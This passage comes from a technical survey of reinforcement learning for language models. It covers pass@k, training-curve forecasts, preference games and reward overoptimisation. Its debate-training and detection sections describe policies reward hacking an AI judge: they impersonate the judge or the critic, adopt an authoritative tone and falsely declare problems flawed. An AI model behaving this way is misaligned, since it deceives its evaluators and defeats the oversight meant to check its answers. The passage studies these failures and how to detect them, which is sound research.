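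*KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and training raised the best score among k attempts at every k from 1 to 16. The best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by the starting model. *KARL* interprets this as evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts may be too few to tell, because in the experiments by Yue and colleagues the starting models often overtook the trained ones only at larger k. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training may mainly make existing solutions easier to sample, and asks whether the starting model could match the trained model's performance with other sampling settings and larger budgets.

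The evidence for falling coverage can be weak too. Verma reports that training raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points while its pass@64 dropped from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, which also fits curves to its training runs, found both patterns in the same models. It trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 maths problems and drew 1,024 responses to every test problem. All the tests here are mathematical except BoxNet, where the model has to produce a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets.

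| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

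The study cites *ProRL* (2025), in which prolonged training also widened coverage. Both report that large gains tend to occur where the starting model solves few problems. The study's theory could explain these gains without new abilities. If training makes a model favour some of the strategies it already has, successes that were too rare to sample can become common, and other successes can disappear.

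### What pass@k implies about the gap

Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts, and those problems contribute almost nothing to expected reward. Qwen's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 fell because of two problems. The starting model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, and the trained model solved neither. Losing those four successes lowers the average pass rate over the 30 problems by about 0.0001, while the average rose by 0.18 overall. Even the loss is uncertain, because a model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still have a pass rate of up to 0.29 percent on it, at 95 percent confidence.

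Pass@k can fall without the optimality gap growing. The best policy a network can represent might always solve 60 percent of the problems and never solve the rest. Its pass@1024 would be 60 percent, well below that of many starting models.

Losses on particular problems can reveal more. In one programming problem, the starting Qwen model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. A version trained on both maths and code failed every time, because all its programs were too slow. The two models have the same architecture, so on that problem the trained policy is at least about 0.37 below what the network can represent. The bound does not carry over to the whole test. The trained version's overall pass rate was higher, at 31.6 percent compared with 19.7 percent for the starting model, and recovering the lost problem might worsen its performance on others.

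The BoxNet results show that sampling the starting model can underestimate what training can achieve. With 1,024 responses per task, the starting Qwen model solved 34 percent of the tasks. The version trained on maths solved 51 percent, and the version trained on maths and code solved 67 percent. On one task, the starting Gemma model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained one succeeded in 749.

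Across these samples, the Qwen model trained on maths and code found correct plans for 67 percent of the BoxNet tasks, while the maths-trained version has a pass@1 of 9.9 percent. The maths-trained model is therefore at least 57 points below the best of all policies. No one knows how many of those points its network could gain in single attempts.

### Further training as a test

The gap that matters most to the developer is between the current policy and the best one the network can represent. Further training gives a lower bound on this gap, because the network can represent any policy that training produces. In one GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 percent at step 150 to 42.5 percent at step 450, so the policy at step 150 was at least 16 points below the network's best on those problems. On new problems from the same source, the pass rate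 rose only from 25.1 to 28.3 percent, which gives a bound of about 3 points. The two bounds differ because the gap depends on the set of prompts.

A different training method may improve a policy when more of the same training doesn't. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) first rewarded a model for solving a problem in at least one of several attempts, which encourages varied answers, and then returned to the ordinary reward. In one comparison, this gave an average pass@1 of 64.4 percent, against 63.7 percent with the ordinary reward alone. If the 0.7-point difference is not noise, the run with only the ordinary reward stopped at least that far below the network's best. This lower bound holds even if the extra phase makes the comparison between algorithms unfair.

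*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve. It then gave the model a teacher's help on those problems and continued reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Sampling alone would not have revealed this improvement, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the models rarely or never produced.

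A failed attempt to improve a policy rules out very little. In *Scaling Up RL*, for example, a plateau ended after a reset. Each additional recipe that fails may make a developer more confident that no improvement exists, but how much more depends on how likely the recipe was to find an improvement if there was one, and nobody can measure that for a new model.

Trying many recipes can also produce false improvements. Suppose 20 recipes produce equally good policies, with pass rates near one half, and a developer scores each policy on one response to each of 1,000 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 0.016, and the highest of the 20 will average about 0.03 above the true pass rate. The developer should score the top policy again on fresh prompts before treating its apparent improvement as a bound on the gap.

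### Preference games and exploitability

The methods above assume that every response has its own reward. But people may prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore treats training as a game between two policies, where the winner is the one whose response people prefer. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

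*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) measures the distance from this equilibrium by a duality gap. If W is the highest win rate that any opponent can achieve against π, the definition simplifies to

duality gap = 2W − 1.

Suppose people's preferences in the cycle above never vary. A policy that always gives A loses every time to one that always gives C, so its duality gap is 1. A policy that gives A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time loses to the always-C policy with probability 0.625, counting ties as half, so its gap is 0.25. A policy that chooses evenly among the three has a gap of zero.

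With an ordinary reward, we didn't know the value of the best policy. In this game we do, because an equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against itself. We don't know W, which depends on the strongest possible opponent. Game theorists use *exploitability* to mean how much worse a policy does against that opponent than at equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the duality gap as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

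Finding the strongest opponent is another reinforcement learning problem. The developer keeps π fixed and rewards each response by the probability that people prefer it to a response from π. The opponent's optimality gap then determines how far the measured win rate falls below W. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also defines the duality gap for a game with a KL penalty. In that game, the formula given earlier for the best penalised policy also gives the strongest opponent exactly, but the opponent's value contains the same sum over all responses. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) states that no algorithm can reliably come close to the equilibrium if the reference policy covers the possible responses poorly, or if the model of human preferences has large errors.

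In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in games too large for an exact calculation. They trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning, and used its success against a fixed player to estimate that player's exploitability. The estimate converged to the exact value in small games. In large ones, the opponent learned to exploit strong players, including an agent trained with AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. An agent can therefore play very well against ordinary opponents and still be far from equilibrium.

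A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on the duality gap. If it wins 70 percent of the time, the gap is at least 0.4, but if it wins half the time, the policy may be at equilibrium or the opponent may be poorly trained. The problem is more serious when the estimate becomes the training target, as in *ApproxED* (2023), which trains players to minimise their losses against learned opponents. Its players did better than those of earlier methods in several games, but a low estimated loss could still mean that the learned opponents were weak. Debate training, in which two models argue before a judge, is also a two-player game and has the same problem.

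Best-of-n sampling provides an opponent without any training. If people always prefer the response with the higher score and no two scores are equal, the best of 16 responses beats a fresh one from the same policy with probability 16/17, since each of the 17 is equally likely to be the highest. The duality gap is then at least 0.88, even if every score lies between 0.500 and 0.501 and the gap in reward is therefore at most 0.001. So a policy can be almost optimal in reward but far from equilibrium in the preference game.

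## Can the final performance be predicted from the training curve?

Developers can measure how much a run still had to gain by training for longer, but only after doing the extra computation. Several research groups try to predict the gain earlier by fitting a curve to the first part of a run and extending it. These forecasts are often accurate when the curve is extended a moderate distance, but they estimate only the recipe ceiling, not the best performance the network can represent.

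### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) by the formula

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the recipe ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the run has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Late in a run, doubling the computation divides the remaining distance to A by about 2^B. The curve rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off when plotted against the logarithm of C.

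The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights to solve maths problems. The researchers compared individual design choices by their pass rates on the 1,000 held-out problems, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested each component again in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

Finally, they trained the model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because the pass rate follows a different pattern there. The extended curve closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000.

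To find the best fit, they tried ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid, and calculated the best B for each pair. Three repetitions of the same training run gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

### One forecast in numbers

The fit for the longest run gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. Suppose that the run started at a pass rate of 0.30. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the run has made 1/1.075, or 93 percent, of its total gain, and

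R = 0.30 + 0.345 × 0.930 = 0.621.

The same calculation gives 0.637 at 100,000 hours and 0.643 at 200,000. Stopping at 50,000 hours therefore gives up 0.016 compared with a run twice as long and 0.024 compared with an endless one, which can help a developer decide whether to pay for another 50,000 hours.

However, the second half of the run was a weak test of the ceiling, because the fitted curve rises by at most about 0.03 between 50,000 and 100,000 hours, whatever the starting pass rate. In the example, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by only 0.016. Another forecast, with no ceiling, is a straight line against the logarithm of computation that continues the curve's slope at 50,000 hours. It gives 0.647 at 100,000 hours, only 0.010 above the S-curve. The line and the S-curve differ clearly only much later, reaching 0.735 and 0.645 respectively at a million hours.

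Developers sometimes need to forecast that far ahead. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning computation for o3 as for o1. In their own longest tests, Khatri and colleagues extended the fitted range by a factor of two to three.

### Changes that move the ceiling

In the same study, using higher precision in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though a run that had flattened at 0.52 would have looked finished. Removing the higher precision from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but hurt the larger one. The ceiling therefore depends on the combination of choices, and the benefits of separate fixes do not simply add up.

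Khatri and colleagues also moved the ceiling by changing the length of responses, the batch size and the model:

| Setup | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch size 768, responses of up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

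A setup with a higher ceiling can look worse for a long time. If runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 both start at 0.30, the fitted curves give 0.589 for the smaller batch and 0.460 for the larger after 10,000 hours. The larger batch overtakes it only at about 38,000 hours. By then the smaller batch is within 0.002 of its ceiling, and an engineer looking only at that run would see no reason to continue or change anything.

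The starting weights can matter even more. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the whole training process on chess, where experiments take little compute. They trained small language models on records of human games, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. They fitted a ceiling to the puzzle results of each of ten models with 20 million weights. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models that had learned to predict human games better.

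All ten models had the same architecture, so any of them could in principle have had the same weights as the best one. If the fits are right, the weakest run was heading for a level 0.35 below one that the same network can approach, and no amount of further reinforcement learning with the same recipe would have closed that gap. The gap cannot be detected from the weakest run's curve alone.

The formula also assumes that training stays stable. With a positive B and a ceiling above the starting point, the curve can only rise, but some runs collapse. The original setup in the study by Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of responses exceeded the length limit and were cut off. A curve fitted to the stable part of such a run predicts improvement that does not happen.

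A ceiling on one set of prompts also does not apply to another. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems was still rising.

### Curves without a ceiling

Other researchers have fitted their runs equally well with curves that never level off. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on more than 50,000 maths problems. They described the share of test problems that a model fails, L, by

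log L = −k × log C + E,

where k measures how fast the model learns and E is a constant. The formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the results. Fits to early training steps predicted the later ones, and fits to the smaller models predicted how fast the largest would learn. The same form also worked for Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

The only ceiling on this curve is a pass rate of 1, because L falls towards zero as C grows, but the models will not necessarily reach it. If a model fails half of its test problems and k is 0.1, ten times as much computation lowers the failure rate to 40 percent, but lowering it to 5 percent takes ten billion times the original amount. In the experiments, the largest Qwen model peaked at about 59 percent correct and the largest Llama model at about 50 percent.

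The trend also depends on a supply of problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that a model could go through a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without clear harm. After 100 passes, it showed signs of overfitting, which means adapting to the training problems at the expense of new ones.

Khatri and colleagues compared the S-curve with a different power law, A − D/C^B, which does have a ceiling. When they fitted it to hours 1,500 to 50,000 of their longest run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, but when they left out the hours before 5,000, it gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65, so the S-curve was clearly the better choice there. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as hours 30,000 to 60,000. A developer with a shorter run would have had to choose between 0.645 and 1.0 based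 on experience with other runs.

Past runs do not all favour the same curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, with scores plotted against the logarithm of computation. On average, both fits explained more than 99 percent of the variation. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. In the run trained on maths and code, scores flattened, and the S-curve predicted them better on most tests, while the line increasingly overestimated them.

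The fitted ceilings in these runs were fragile. The study measured training both in GPU-hours and in steps, which should make little difference to where a run ends:

| Training data and test | Ceiling from GPU-hours | Ceiling from steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, AIME 2024 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Maths, MATH500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Maths and code, AIME 2024 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Maths and code, LiveCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.380 |

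For the maths run on MATH500, the fitted ceiling was 1.000 only because the researchers capped the pass rate at 1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the fitted ceiling fell by more than 0.10 when they measured training in steps instead of GPU-hours. They conclude that their fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

It also explains theoretically why both curves fit so well. In a simplified model of training, where the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out, both curves approximate the true reward curve with an error that shrinks with the square of the range covered. Either curve should therefore fit well over a short range. Even in this model, the ceiling of the fitted S-curve need not equal the reward's final level.

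According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model also followed a straight line, rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. A pass rate cannot rise this way forever, because it would exceed 1, but the line does not show when the curve will bend.

### Runs that stop before they flatten

Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their larger chess models. They trained models of four sizes, up to 680 million weights, in 36 combinations of earlier training and model size. Only the 20-million-weight runs went on long enough for performance to level off. Finding a ceiling for the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run, so they fitted a straight line to those runs.

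Their formula for the slope of the S-curve helps explain why the ceiling is so hard to find early. For each tenfold increase in computation, the pass rate rises at a rate of

2.3 × B × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀).

Curves with different ceilings (A) can have the same slope if B differs as well. Suppose a run started at 0.2 and has reached 0.4 after 10,000 GPU-hours. One curve has A = 0.6, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 10,000, and another has A = 1.0, B = 1 and C_mid = 30,000. Both pass through 0.4 at 10,000 hours with a slope of 0.345 per tenfold increase in compute. Before that point they never differ by more than 0.018, and refitting the second curve would bring them even closer. They reach 0.496 and 0.520 at 20,000 hours, and 0.588 and 0.815 at 100,000 hours.

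With enough held-out prompts and responses, an engineer might detect a difference of 0.018, but only if real training followed one of the two formulas exactly. A small departure from the formula could have the same effect on the data as a large change in the ceiling.

For this reason, a stable fit is not enough. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the S-curve to the share of training problems that a system learning to prove theorems had solved at least once. Removing up to 30 percent of the latest data, or half of the points at random, changed the fitted ceiling by only 1.1 percent. These checks show that measurement noise has little influence on the fit, but they can't test whether the formula is right, because every refit uses the same one. The study calls the true ceilings "unobservable" and uses its fits to supplement long runs.

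A fit can be wrong even when the recipe stays the same. In the three-response problem from the convergence theory, one run stayed just below 0.9 for thousands of steps before it moved on to the best response and reached almost 1.0. An S-curve fitted to that plateau would have given a ceiling of about 0.9.

Forecasts can reach much further when they predict a agent's Elo rating instead of its average reward. In the Elo system, which is used in chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that agents' average reward did not grow smoothly with computation, but that a version of the Elo rating did, rising in proportion to the logarithm of computation. The researchers could extrapolate this trend over a hundredfold increase in computation. However, Elo ratings have no maximum,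 so an accurate forecast of an agent's rating does not show how far the agent is from optimal.

### A ceiling predicted from entropy

A different kind of forecast uses the policy's entropy in place of computation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on maths and code. Entropy fell quickly while accuracy rose, and both changes slowed together. Over runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps used up 73 percent of the entropy lost and brought 76 percent of the gain in accuracy. The relation followed a simple formula,

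R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are fitted numbers. When the entropy is used up, H is 0 and accuracy is b − a, which is the predicted ceiling.

Two measurements are enough for a rough forecast. Suppose accuracy is 0.30 when entropy H is 0.5, and 0.50 when H has fallen to 0.2. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.468 and b = 1.072, so the predicted ceiling is about 0.60, which is 0.10 above the current accuracy.

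Cui and colleagues tested such forecasts on the Qwen2.5 models. They fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on code. Three algorithms, including GRPO, gave the same curve for the same model, so they inferred that a and b reflect the model and its training data, not the algorithm. If that held in general, b − a would come much closer to measuring a limit of the network than the ceiling of an S-curve does.

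However, the reason entropy falls suggests that the limit comes from the training method. In their analysis, a training step lowers entropy when tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability have a high advantage, and raises it when rare tokens do. Successful responses consist mostly of likely tokens, so entropy usually falls. Verma describes a feedback loop in which the policy repeats what has worked, samples fewer alternatives, produces fewer new successes and narrows further. Learning stops at zero entropy, whether the one remaining response to each prompt is right or wrong.

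Changing how training treats a small share of tokens breaks the loop. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods for tokens that are both likely and highly rewarded. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the most extreme ones. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation of a widely used training program, the methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-weight model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-weight one. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the larger model scored about 15 points higher than it did with GRPO. The network was the same, so the GRPO policy was at least about 15 points below the best the network can represent on those problems, apart from sampling error.

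Ordinary settings, such as the clipping range in PPO and GRPO, also change how fast a run loses entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the lower clipping limit tends to raise entropy and the upper limit tends to reduce it, so adjusting them is enough to prevent a collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training problems also affect entropy. It reduced the collapse and improved results by changing the weight of tokens with a positive advantage.

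Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their formula applies to training without such interventions and may not be universal. It does not seem to cover Khatri and colleagues' runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Those runs had nearly the same entropy at every step, but the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks throughout. If a and b depended only on the model and the data, equal entropy would have meant equal accuracy.

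## What if the reward is only a proxy?

So far, "optimal" has meant optimal under the reward used in training. If that reward only approximates what developers want, the optimality gap can shrink while the quality of the responses falls, so developers could not rely on even an exact measurement of the gap to decide when to stop training.

The three-response problem from the convergence theory shows how this can happen. In one run, the expected reward stayed just below 0.9 before the policy moved on to the response worth 1.0. Suppose these rewards are a reward model's scores, the response scored 0.9 is a correct answer, and the response scored 1.0 is a wrong answer in a confident tone. On the plateau, where the gap is about 0.1, the policy nearly always answers correctly, but by the end of the run the gap is close to zero and the policy is nearly always wrong. A developer who trained until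 the gap closed would have trained past the best policy of the run.

### Overoptimisation

The *true reward* is the quality that developers care about, and the *proxy reward* is the imperfect measure of it used in training. *Overoptimisation* means training against the proxy reward until the true reward falls. Many researchers use *reward hacking* for behaviour that earns proxy reward without earning true reward.

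Studying overoptimisation requires the true reward, but paying people to judge responses throughout many training runs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these labels. They then used PPO to train a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and scored the policy with the gold model during training.

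The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted numbers that depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

The gain at the peak is b × d. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak gain is 1.79, at d = 4.5, which corresponds to about 20 nats. The gain falls slowly at first and is still 1.66 at 40 nats. At 148 nats it is zero, and the gold model rates the policy no higher than before training.

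A developer can estimate d during training but needs gold scores to fit a and b. The peak's position is also very sensitive to b. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 106. In the experiments, a hardly depended on the proxy's size and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak score for one proxy from the results for others, though those results also required gold scores.

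A KL penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also note that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and that the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

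Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

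on average, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a move of about 2.6 nats and 300,000 support 8.7. Having 500 times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. In experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model, the peak gain grew with M roughly as this formula predicts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples instead of training a policy, and they located every peak with gold scores. Their result suggests how fast the limit on K should grow with the data, but a developer who doesn't know p cannot calculate the limit itself.

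### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule doesn't require observing the true reward, but it does need an upper limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

They work with tasks that have finitely many states and actions, and describe a policy by a list, η, of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries of η, as earnings were in the workshop problem. The weights are the rewards, so a reward function gives a direction in the space of these lists. They measure a proxy's error by the angle between its direction and the true reward's, after removing the parts of each that no policy can affect.

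Suppose a training step moves η in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy reward, and the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward is then at most φ + θ. If this sum is below 90 degrees, the step increases the true reward, whichever direction within θ is the right one. If the sum is above 90 degrees, at least one possible true reward falls. The rule is to stop before taking such a step, which means stopping when

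(gain in proxy reward) / (distance η moves) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's vector.

If ‖R‖ is 1 and θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5. A step of length 0.2 that adds 0.15 to the proxy reward has a ratio of 0.75, so training continues. If the next step has the same length but would add only 0.08, its ratio is 0.4, and training stops even though the proxy reward could still rise. With θ = 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34, and training would continue.

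If θ is a valid limit and the ratio falls steadily during the run, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy in the run. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues on small tasks, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases without the rule and in none with it. Because the rule is designed for every possible true reward within θ, it often stops training too early for the actual one. The average loss was between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the task. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the researchers warn that the result can be as bad as having no rule.

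They suggest estimating θ from a sample of expert judgements, but in a language model θ would weight every possible text equally, including gibberish that the policy will never write. If each response to a prompt counts as one action, and the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 over all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, then ‖R‖ is 10²⁴⁹⁹. A policy that spreads nearly all its probability over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts can have a ratio of at most about 10⁵⁰⁰. The rule would therefore stop training at the first step unless sin θ were below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹, which would require an almost perfect proxy.

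### Errors with heavy tails

Developers more often rely on the KL penalty to limit the harm from reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that how well the penalty protects against these errors depends on how often very large ones occur. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. A normal distribution has a light tail.

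Suppose the reference policy's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A new policy could give such responses 1 percent of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its proxy reward would be higher by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence would be only 0.08 nats, and 99 percent of its responses would be no better. If it instead gave responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts, its proxy reward would rise by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By giving responses with even larger errors even less often, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no change in true reward.

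Heavy tails also make the exact gap formula, β log Z − J_β(π), useless. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so every policy would be infinitely far from the optimum. A real model has a finite number of possible texts, so Z is finite, but a few extreme texts that nobody has sampled could determine its value.

The KL penalty works when the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no maximum. They acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice.

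They also looked at the scores of two open reward models, which mostly appeared light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring texts found one that scored about 1.9 above the average, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the language model. Later reward models may have heavier tails. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure but does not prevent overoptimisation, which occurs in the three-response problem even though all its scores lie between 0 and 1.

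### Debate training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured overoptimisation in a much more capable model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses a language model as the judge that assigns rewards. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no further training. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

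The researchers knew the answer to every problem. In the first two of the following setups, they used the answers only to measure accuracy:

- In the baseline, the policy plays "Alice", who writes a solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the share of votes in Alice's favour.
- In debate, the same policy also plays "Bob", who writes a short critique of the solution before the judge votes. If Alice's share of the votes is r, Bob's reward is 1 − r.
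- In the comparison run, a program checks the final answer, which gives a verifiable reward.

Baseline accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. About 90 percent of its responses contained such impersonation 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent of the way. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answers were correct.

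With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for many steps. The verifiable reward reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the verifiable reward. The improvement in peak accuracy is less certain than the improvement in stability. The experiment had three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with the verifiable reward, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate confidence in the comparison of peaks.

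A developer without the true answers could not count on getting the baseline's 72.6 percent. The researchers found that peak by measuring accuracy, and they stress that nobody can identify the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) without true answers. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest reward would have picked one from after the peak. Testing on held-out problems would not have helped if the same judge scored them, because the policy's tricks worked nearly as well there as on the training problems.

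Debate makes the choice of checkpoint less important, but a stable policy may still be far from optimal. The run with the verifiable reward started from the same model, so the network can represent a policy at least about 2.6 points more accurate than the best debate policy, apart from sampling error. The reward curve is also harder to interpret in debate, because Alice's share of the votes can stay constant while both players improve. When the researchers matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later checkpoints, neither player showed consistent progress after about 40 percent of training.

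Debate, on which some researchers also base a safety argument, worked only with careful balancing. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, hacking became faster, though letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the loss. All these results come from problems with one correct answer, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot in more subjective tasks.

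### Detecting the turning point

Other researchers have tried to detect hacking as it happens. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for such methods by giving a language-model judge a known flaw, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could tell when the policy began to exploit it. It did so in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

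They then gave an AI agent the training logs without the clean scores. The agent compared early and late responses and found the start of hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in one run. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent's result is encouraging, but each run had a single planted flaw, and the comparison included no healthy runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

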